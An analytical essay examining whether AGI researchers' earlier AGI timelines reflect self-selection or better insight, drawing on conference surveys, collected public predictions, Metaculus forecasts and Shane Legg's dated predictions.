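# Why AGI Researchers Forecast AGI Sooner: Self-Selection or Better Insight

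## The gap in conference surveys and two explanations for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. When AI research began in the 1950s, researchers promised AGI within a few decades, but most then turned to narrower scientific and engineering problems. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) recounts that by the early 2010s only a small minority still pursued general intelligence directly, typically under the label AGI. AGI researchers are people who work explicitly towards AGI or attend conferences devoted to it.

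A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually the year by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance. AGI researchers tend to have shorter timelines than other AI researchers. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* (AI Impacts) found that in public predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for others in AI. Polls of "AI experts" often mix the two groups, and *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) estimated that the mix can move the median answer by around two decades.

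The weight the earlier dates deserve depends on what causes the gap. One explanation is self-selection, meaning that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to become AGI researchers. The other is insight, meaning that AGI researchers have knowledge or a better method that makes their forecasts more accurate, not merely earlier.

### How selection alone makes a gap

Suppose all AI researchers know the same things but still disagree about when AGI will come. Suppose also that their estimates of the years remaining follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the estimates form a bell curve. This distribution suits waiting times, which can't be negative but can last centuries. Let the median be 40 years and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm be 0.9, so that about two thirds of researchers answer between 16 and 98 years.

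Suppose the quarter of people with the earliest estimates, all below about 22 years, become AGI researchers. Their median is the 12.5th percentile of the whole population, 40 × e^(−1.15 × 0.9), or about 14 years. The median of everyone else is the 62.5th percentile, 40 × e^(0.32 × 0.9), or about 53 years. A survey of both groups would find a gap of nearly four decades, even though no one knows anything that the others don't.

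Real careers sort people less sharply. Suppose instead that only a few researchers go into AGI research, and that someone whose estimate is half as long as another's is twice as likely to join. This multiplies the median by e^(−0.81), giving about 18 years for AGI researchers against roughly 40 for the rest, which is still 55% shorter. The size of the gap depends on how much people disagree to begin with, and there would be no gap if everyone started with the same estimate.

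AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes the sorting in two stages. Optimists are more likely to enter AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to move on into AGI. It also notes that both groups end up off-centre. In the example with the sharp cut, AGI researchers, the smaller group, are 26 years below the common median, while everyone else is 13 years above it.

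The selected group could still be right. If AGI arrived in year 15 of the example, the AGI researchers' forecasts would look better than their colleagues', even though the sorting would have been the same.

### What insight would look like

The case for insight is that AGI researchers are, in Grace's phrase, "close enough to the action" to see what is coming, while everyone else learns of it later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives a current version of the argument, that the people building AGI have the most visibility into the next generation of systems. That describes the staff of a large AI company today better than it describes the attendees of a small conference in 2009, about half of whom worked in universities.

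If AGI researchers do have better insight, they should be more accurate than other AI researchers on questions that can soon be checked, such as whether a machine will pass a specific test by the end of next year. This includes cases where the right answer is "not yet". They should also be able to give reasons that the others lack. An early forecast does not by itself show either, because people with less knowledge of AI can also give early dates. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* reports that when the AI professor Toby Walsh asked when there would be a 50% chance that a computer could do most human professions, the median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts.

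Grace also raises the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. People trying to build AGI who are too optimistic about their own work will also expect AGI too soon. Selection happens before people join the field and the planning fallacy afterwards, but both would make AGI researchers' forecasts early for reasons unrelated to what they know.

### The 2018 survey

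The most careful comparison is *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached attendees at random at three meetings. Two were large mainstream conferences held back to back in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The third was the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI) in Prague. It included that year's AGI conference, a meeting on biologically inspired architectures and a workshop on neural-symbolic learning, so not everyone there was an AGI researcher in the strict sense.

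They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 119 from ICML and IJCAI and 45 from HLAI. Those counts give completion rates of 42% and 37.5%. (The rates printed in the paper, 37.5% and 50.6%, do not match its own counts.)

The questionnaire did not use the term AGI or similar terms. Respondents instead estimated the number of years until each of five scenarios had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having occurred. Each scenario was defined by the share of "human tasks" that AI could perform at least as well as a typical human. Human tasks were those that people are currently paid to do. In three scenarios, a collection of narrow systems covers 50%, 90% or 99% of these tasks. In the other two, a broadly capable system, meaning a single algorithm with many uses, covers 90% or 99%. The 99% broad scenario comes closest to AGI.

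To isolate the effect of the conference, Gruetzemacher and colleagues jointly fitted two regression equations to data from 157 respondents, controlling for occupation, region and gender. They had excluded seven people whose jobs, such as sales or journalism, did not make them experts. The first equation modeled the logarithm of the number of years to a 50% chance. The second modeled respondents' uncertainty, measured as the logarithm of the number of years between their 10% and 90% answers.

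For the 99% broad system, the HLAI coefficient is −0.774 on a log scale. Since e^(−0.774) is 0.46, HLAI attendees gave medians about 54% shorter than comparable people at the other conferences. This assumes that "log" in the paper means the natural logarithm, which is the default in R, the statistical language its authors used.

| Scenario | Median for a 50% chance, all respondents | HLAI median shorter by (coefficient) | p | HLAI 10–90% range narrower by (coefficient) | p |
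|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 10 years | 31% (−0.378) | 0.061 | 41% (−0.527) | 0.043 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 25 years | 49% (−0.676) | 0.002 | 57% (−0.855) | 0.001 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 32.5 years | 50% (−0.687) | <0.001 | 51% (−0.705) | 0.004 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 50 years | 46% (−0.624) | 0.002 | 46% (−0.624) | 0.019 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 50 years | 54% (−0.774) | <0.001 | 53% (−0.758) | 0.005 |

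For the four more demanding scenarios, HLAI attendees expected to wait about half as long. That is close to the 55% that the looser sorting rule produced in the worked example. The match doesn't prove that sorting caused the gap, because the spread of 0.9 was an assumption, but even loose sorting could produce a gap of this size.

The abstract describes the conference effect as statistically significant for all forecasts, but this is true only at a threshold of p < 0.1. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the effect is not significant for the median forecast of the 50% narrow scenario (p = 0.061). The journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), makes the more modest claim that attendees of the different conferences had similar forecasts for the current decade, and that the HLAI group's forecasts were shorter only for the more extreme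 scenarios.

The abstract also reports "less uncertainty" among HLAI attendees, but the table suggests that this mostly follows from their shorter timelines. Better-informed people should give narrower ranges, but halving the wait until every date in a forecast also halves the number of years between the 10% and 90% points. For three of the five scenarios, the range shrinks by almost exactly the same proportion as the median, so relative to the wait, HLAI attendees were about as unsure as everyone else. The range shrinks somewhat more than the median only in the 50% and 90% narrow scenarios.

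Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer above 5,000 years, which the paper treats as "never" and leaves out of the numerical analysis. The paper doesn't break these fifteen down by conference, but if most came from Stockholm, the real gap is larger than the table shows. The regression, including all its controls, explains only 6% to 16% of the variation in the log medians, so most of the disagreement was between people at the same conference.

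### Earlier surveys at AGI conferences

The older surveys are smaller and rougher. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009, all but four of them active in AI research. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. To pass, a machine must be taken for a human in conversation. When some participants asked which version of the test was meant, the authors suggested an hour of conversation instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might game the shorter test. In *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), AI Impacts warns that the attendees were "probably highly selected for being optimistic".

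The survey sampled nobody from outside AGI, so it can't measure a gap between AGI researchers and others. The nearest comparison is a poll at AI@50, a 2006 anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, where 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote that their results broadly "concur" with that poll, which is a generous reading. But simulating "every aspect of human intelligence" is also much harder than holding an hour's conversation, and the wording of the question matters a great deal in this field. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about high-level machine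 intelligence or the full automation of labour.

The AGI-09 answers contain two hints about the causes of the gap. Participants thought that an extra $100 billion in funding would change the dates by only a few years. People who shorten their timelines to attract money would be unlikely to say that extra funding would make so little difference, so this counts slightly against self-interest as the explanation. Participants also disagreed about the order of milestones, with some placing Nobel-quality science before the Turing test and others after it. A group with a shared view of how AGI will develop ought to agree more than that.

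Two years later James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed the attendees of AGI-11. Mills, in *AGI-11 survey*, reports 60 replies from more than 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. Each respondent could define AGI differently, and the survey again had no outside group. The same was true of a separate poll at the 2018 HLAI conference, in which nearly 40% of respondents expected AGI within five to ten years, according to Future Timeline (2018).

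Müller and Bostrom did include outsiders. In 2012 and 2013 they sent the same questionnaire to four groups, asking when there would be "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". The AGI group came from two conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The PT-AI group came from a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and its members were mostly theorists and often sceptical of large claims. The EETN group came from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the TOP100 group was the hundred most cited living authors in AI.

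| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

At the 50% mark the AGI group was eight to ten years ahead of the others. Counted from 2013, its wait was about a quarter shorter than that of the most cited authors, a smaller gap than the one in 2018. At the 10% mark there was hardly any difference, and the Greek researchers were the earliest. The gap is also sensitive to the choice of average: the mean year for a 50% chance was 2073 in the AGI group and 2072 among the most cited authors, because a few very late answers pull the means upward. (The summary table in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* has 2040 for the most cited authors,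 which would erase the gap; the original paper has 2050.)

A ten-year gap between survey forecasts is not large in this literature. Müller and Bostrom mention a 2011 conference poll with a median of 2050, ten years later than the AGI-09 median, although many of the same people attended both conferences. More recently, the median in surveys of machine-learning authors fell from 2060 to 2047 in one year, according to a table by AI Impacts.

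The response rates raise the possibility of a second kind of selection, since people who expect AGI soon may be more willing to make a forecast at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused, telling Müller and Bostrom that "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from the group of most cited authors and gave earlier dates than that group's median. This did not support the worry, but three answers are too few to show much either way. Müller and Bostrom left the AGI group out of this check because it "appears already biased in the opposite direction". They were assuming that selection explains the group's early dates, but nothing in their data shows that it does.

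### Why the forecasts cannot explain the gap

All these surveys collected dates at a single moment, and every explanation leads to earlier dates from AGI researchers. Grace considered whether the full spread of answers might help tell the explanations apart. If the planning fallacy were the cause, the AGI curve should look like the general AI curve squeezed towards the present. If selection were the cause, it should look like the early part of the general curve, and if insight were, it might form a narrower band. She concluded that all three would produce similar graphs and that all roughly fitted the public predictions she had.

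Müller and Bostrom came closer to asking for reasons by having respondents pick the research approaches most likely to lead to HLMI. The groups mostly agreed, except on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors chose. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents picked and the dates they gave. If the AGI group's early dates rested on a technical idea that others had missed, the question was too coarse to reveal it.

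A better design would follow the same people from before they chose a specialism. If future AGI researchers already gave early dates as students, selection would be the natural explanation. If their dates became earlier only after they joined the field, either insight or the planning fallacy could be responsible, and only the track record of their predictions could show which. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no such record on AGI itself.

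Gruetzemacher and colleagues did try to assess respondents' accuracy. Their 2018 questionnaire included four calibration questions, each asking for the probability of a milestone within about three years. Two were about whether autonomous vehicles would reach level four (driving themselves under limited conditions) by the end of 2019 and level five (driving themselves anywhere) by the end of 2021. The third was about the quality of DeepMind's milestones. The fourth differed by venue. Respondents in Stockholm judged whether OpenAI would beat a professional human team at the video game Dota 2, while those in Prague judged whether deepfakes would affect the upcoming American elections.

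Not all of these could be checked when the authors wrote, so as a substitute they flagged anyone who answered 0% or 100% to any of the four questions, on the principle that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future. They called this measure naïve calibration, and it flagged 41 of the 157 experts. Adding the flag to the regression changed the HLAI gap little. The gap fell from 54% to 52% for the 99% broad system and from 31% to 27% for the 50% narrow system, where p rose to 0.116, above even the authors' own threshold.

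The authors call the exercise inconclusive, which was almost inevitable because the flag detects one bad habit and doesn't compare any answer with what happened. A respondent who gave 99% to four events that never occurred would pass.

The deadlines passed long ago, but no one seems to have published accuracy scores by conference. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a later research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), still listed a careful evaluation of the targets in recent AI surveys and their outcomes as future work. The forecasting experts they consulted rated the validation of AI forecasts as the most important of the questions they were asked to rate.

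The score would be weak evidence because only three of the four questions were asked at both conferences, two of those three were about cars, and the one on DeepMind may be hard to score. But no level-five car existed at the end of 2021, so whichever conference gave that the lower probability did better on that question. The answers are presumably still in the survey's files.

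## Collected public predictions and who chooses to make them

Most public predictions come from people who chose to make one in a book, an article or a talk, whereas conference surveys collect answers from people who attended. Public predictions go back to the 1950s, long before the first AGI conference, but people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to say so in public.

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the main collection for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

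### The 2012 study

Armstrong converted each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint when a predictor gave a range, and the median prediction when a source reported several experts. He had to interpret vague phrases such as "during this century", so the dates partly depend on his judgement.

The predicted dates varied widely, commonly by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no group stood out as experts on AI timelines. They had expected this because experts tend to predict well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody gets feedback on the arrival of AGI.

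This result would have counted against both explanations of the AGI researchers' early dates, because selection and insight each imply that people inside a field should forecast differently from people outside it.

A cluster of predictions about twenty years out need not be a sign of bias. The log-normal distribution in the earlier example, for instance, peaks at about 18 years. A popular explanation for the cluster is that such a date makes the predictor's work sound relevant without any risk of being proved wrong mid-career, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* found weak evidence of a cluster around 20 years and little evidence that a bias causes it.

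Armstrong and Sotala also thought it telling that 15 failed predictions followed much the same pattern. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict a technology will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine coined the name in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's date of death for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the estimated death. If the differences had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about one in six would have fallen in that range. The law has little support in these data,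 so it is a poor explanation for early dates.

### The 2016 correction

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have a column for "expert authority", one of eight labels for how someone had arrived at a prediction. In that column, 62 predictions were marked and 33 were not, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that someone must have misread the column.

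"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave a date without explaining it, as well as non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber all appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. These duplicates made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but other placements were odd too. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

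The error invalidates the finding that experts and non-experts give similar dates. It doesn't affect the wide disagreement, the Maes-Garreau test or the cluster in the full dataset, where 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

AI Impacts had sorted the predictors by occupation, and after the correction Armstrong recalculated his figures for the new groups. The table combines his percentages, as Grace published them, with AI Impacts' medians and group sizes for predictions made since 2000.

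| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers' predictions look more like those of futurists than those of other AI researchers, but the groups are very small. Armstrong's percentages seem to include predictions from before 2000, since they fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8. If so, 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers chose a date 10 to 25 years ahead. Even if the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six.

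The sorting was also rough. According to Grace, a colleague did it from his knowledge of the field and some online searching. He didn't think he had looked at the dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. If an early date made him more likely to classify someone as an AGI researcher, the sorting would have widened the gap.

### How much of the gap could be selection

AI Impacts puts the gap between AGI researchers' predictions and those of other AI researchers at about five years for the earliest predictors in each group and at least sixty years for the latest. Grace thought selection, the planning fallacy and expertise would all produce curves that diverge like this. In the earlier example, the looser sorting rule shortens every percentile by 55%. The curve would be exactly the same if a planning fallacy made everyone in AGI underestimate the wait by 55%, or if they knew that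 the remaining work really was 55% shorter than others think.

AI Impacts instead tried to estimate an upper limit on the bias. It argued that there are several reasons to expect AGI researchers' forecasts to be too early and few to expect them to be too late, so selection probably accounts for at most the whole gap of about two decades. It also expected most of the bias to be in AGI researchers' forecasts, because they are the smaller group.

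The argument about group size holds up well. If sorting only splits one population in two, the groups' average departures from the common mean must cancel when weighted by group size. Suppose 5% of AI researchers go into AGI and the gap between the groups is 18 years. The AGI researchers' average prediction would then be about 17 years too early and everyone else's about one year too late. This calculation is only approximate for medians. In the earlier example, where a quarter of researchers went into AGI, their median shifted by two thirds of the gap, instead of the three quarters expected for means. The relevant sizes are those of the two fields, not the numbers of predictions in the collection, where the groups are almost equal.

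If selection explains the entire gap, then, the sensible correction is to use the date that other AI researchers give.

The upper limit is less secure, because it fails if working on AGI also teaches people how hard it is. Selection might make AGI researchers' forecasts 25 years too early and experience might move them back by seven, leaving an 18-year gap that understates the effect of selection. AI Impacts allows that expertise could push dates either way, and experience has made AI researchers more cautious before, for example in the 1970s. The gap also doesn't measure any optimism that AGI researchers share with the rest of AI, and with 13 and 16 predictions its true size could be well above or below 18 years.

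AI Impacts points out that a tally of everyone's views becomes biased when some groups make predictions more often than others. Sorting people into fields does not bias the tally by itself. AGI researchers were a small minority of AI researchers, yet they made 13 of the 29 predictions from AGI and other AI researchers since 2000.

### Who speaks up

To check whether people who expect AGI soon are more likely to publish a date, we can compare public predictions with a poll from the same period. In a 2016 review of past forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found only one early poll. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50.

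The famous public predictions of the previous fifteen years were much more optimistic than the answers of Michie's respondents. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. These dates would have put Good and Minsky in or near the most optimistic quarter of the respondents. Timing may explain part of the difference, since optimism in the field had begun to fade by 1972.

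The collection contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Michie's respondents had views about the date, but hardly anyone in the field published one. Muehlhauser suggests that the sceptics among the early AI scientists may likewise have had less reason to write than the optimists.

AI Impacts guesses that this kind of selection makes the median of voluntary statements less than a decade earlier than that of surveys, and that the effect of optimists becoming experts is around two decades. Michie's answer categories are too broad to allow a better estimate.

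### The failed forecasts of 1956–1973

The early predictions are also evidence about insight, because the people who made them were as close to the work as anyone. Muehlhauser found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some leading researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. By 1970 Good had moved his date to about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years before.

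Some of the best-known examples are less damning than they seem. In 1960 Simon claimed that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage, which was about the division of labour, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical environments and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, giving it as Ronald. Its writer, Brad Darrach, was later counted as an expert himself.

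Not everyone close to the work agreed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, was equally doubtful. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, told him that his picture of the field was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Pierce was right about the timing, and McCarthy, who seems to have shared Minsky's optimism then, was wrong.

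This is one episode, and the methods of the 1960s have little in common with today's. But it shows that people with direct experience of building AI could still be decades too early, and that a careful outsider could do better. Muehlhauser thought he might have shared the optimism if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours at the time, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

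After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, which were narrow commercial programs. When public predictions became common again, they came from a small circle. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser classified, five came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist blogger, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these three sources account for about 70% of the forecasts.

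The people who built the collection belonged to much the same circle as the forecasters. MIRI commissioned it, one of the 1990s futurists co-founded MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created. People from mainstream machine learning might have found different forecasts, and Muehlhauser found several that the collection had missed. The futurists had also been talking to one another for years, so their 18 opinions weren't independent.

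### Metaculus

Since 2020 the most quoted public forecasts of AGI have come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions and scores them once the answer is known. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* notes that anyone can take part. Metaculus forecasters are not AGI researchers as a group, but they choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who answer the AGI questions are unusually interested in AI.

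The main question is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. According to a copy from February 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a single unified system must be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine and can send text, images and audio;
- assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions;
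- average at least 90% on a large set of questions covering many subjects;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the question that also requires at least 75% in every subject. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the model car requirement could delay the date. It also considers the definition too loose because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

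A companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, has less demanding criteria. Blockchain News reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought in February 2026 that AI had already met several of the question's milestones.

| Time of forecast | General AI, median | General AI, middle 50% | Weakly general AI, median | Source |
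|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | – | about 2051 | 80,000 Hours, The Decoder |
| 2023 | – | – | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 2026–2038 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 2028–2045 | October 2027 | Metaculus |
| First half of 2026 | February 2033 | 2029–2041 | June 2028 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | 2028–2036 | September 2027 | Metaculus |
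| November 2026 or later | April 2030 | – | – | Metaculus |

The median for general AI has moved about forty years earlier since 2020, although it slipped three years later during 2025 before recovering. Either the 2020 forecasts were far too late or the 2026 forecasts are too early, and only the arrival of such a system can settle which. The forecasts for weakly general AI can already be partly checked. In 2023 the median was January 2026, and the question was still open in the second half of that year. The 2023 forecast was therefore somewhat early, though a median date should pass without the event half the time.

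Resolved questions give a better test of whether people who volunteer AI forecasts lean towards early dates. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) looked at 41 questions on whether a development would happen by a given date. The typical forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, which makes the shortfall less surprising. Dillon called the evidence that forecasts leaned early weak. On 16 questions about quantities, progress was faster than predicted in half and slower in the other half. Only two answers fell in the middle 50% of the forecast, so overconfidence was a clearer problem than optimism.

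In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its users' forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The users' combined forecast scored 0.207, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. On 88 questions about quantities and dates, it did much better, with an error of 0.096 on a similar scale, against 0.172 for a forecast that treats every outcome in the range as equally likely. These scores do not show whether the errors were early or late.

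Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether forecasts were too fast or too slow. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions with prize money, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall lean either way, but forecasters made opposite errors on different topics. They expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, the questions closest to AGI, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

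On the resolved questions, volunteers did not consistently lean towards early dates. This is limited evidence about AGI researchers, since probably few of the forecasters were AGI researchers and many of the questions covered a year or less. Nearly all the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts of AI progress for the 18 months to October 2026 had been too slow.

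## Early individual forecasts: Legg, Schmidhuber and Moravec

A few people forecast AGI for the late 2020s long before most researchers took such dates seriously. If they chose those dates because they knew something others didn't, their forecasts would be evidence of better insight. The best-documented case is Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

### Legg's dates

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He then gave a more precise forecast, with a mode (most likely year) of 2025, a mean of 2028, and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 Alexander Kruel asked him when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. That December he said his forecast was unchanged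 and described it as a log-normal distribution with the same mode and mean as in 2009.

The two 2011 versions of Legg's forecast don't quite agree. A log-normal wait has its mode at e^(μ − σ²) and its mean at e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the wait's logarithm. Legg's mode is 14 years from 2011 and his mean is 17, so 1.5σ² = ln(17/14) and σ is about 0.36. The 10%, 50% and 90% years are then about 2021, 2027 and 2036. The years he gave Kruel also fit a log-normal, but with σ at about 0.67, nearly twice the spread. The medians are only a year apart. The main difference is in the late tail, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2036 in the first version and after 2050 in the one he gave Kruel.

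Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the 2009 post, argued that Legg could not be 90% confident in an 18-year window without explaining why others who knew as much about AI and neuroscience were wrong. Some of them, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, gave very different dates. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him. He added that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all these areas.

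In December 2025 Legg still gave a 50% chance by 2028, this time for "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes this as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Minimal AGI is a fair reading of "roughly human level", but the 2009 post did not define the phrase. If it includes the work of the best scientists, Legg's 2025 forecast puts it in the early 2030s.

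The 2025 point forecast was wrong by Legg's own account, since at the end of that year he thought minimal AGI was about two years away. The 50% forecast for 2028 is still open. Both 2011 versions imply about a 43% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, so its absence so far would be only weak evidence against them. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is far beyond most people's mathematical ability. But Legg's test for minimal AGI depends on a system's weakest abilities. The system must pass every typical human cognitive task, and teams with full access to its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

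### Legg's shorter-range predictions

The dates for some of Legg's other predictions have already passed. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg gave in London on 31 October 2009. The talk ended with a scenario in which research groups run almost human-level AGI algorithms on the largest supercomputers before anyone knows how to make them safe. The table scores the parts of that scenario, a supercomputer forecast from the 2009 post, and a prediction from December 2011. FLOPS are calculations per second.

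| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer at about 10^18 FLOPS | 2020 | About two years late; the fastest machine in 2020 reached 0.44 × 10^18 |
| Desktop computers with 10^15 FLOPS widely available | Early 2020s | Missed at standard precision, where the best gaming card of 2022 managed about a twelfth of that |
| Powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning | Early 2020s | Partly right; deep learning became very powerful, but through other designs |
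| Fairly good understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain | Early 2020s | Too vague to score |
| Many groups working on brain-like AGI designs | Early 2020s | Half right; many groups pursue AGI, mostly with language models |
| No practical theory of how to guarantee that AGI is safe | Early 2020s | Right |
| An "impressive proto-AGI" | End of 2019 | Missed |

Legg used "proto-AGI" to mean one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple problems, including new ones. When the deadline came, a LessWrong commenter observed that researchers had rudimentary versions of each ability but that nobody seemed to have tried to combine them.

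The argument resumed in 2022, when DeepMind released Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some commenters thought Gato confirmed the prediction about three years late, and one thought a determined team could have built something similar by 2019. The second point is reasonable, but it changes the prediction from what would exist to what people could have built. Gato also didn't process sound, so it didn't meet Legg's description even in 2022. Legg was a few years too early with this prediction.

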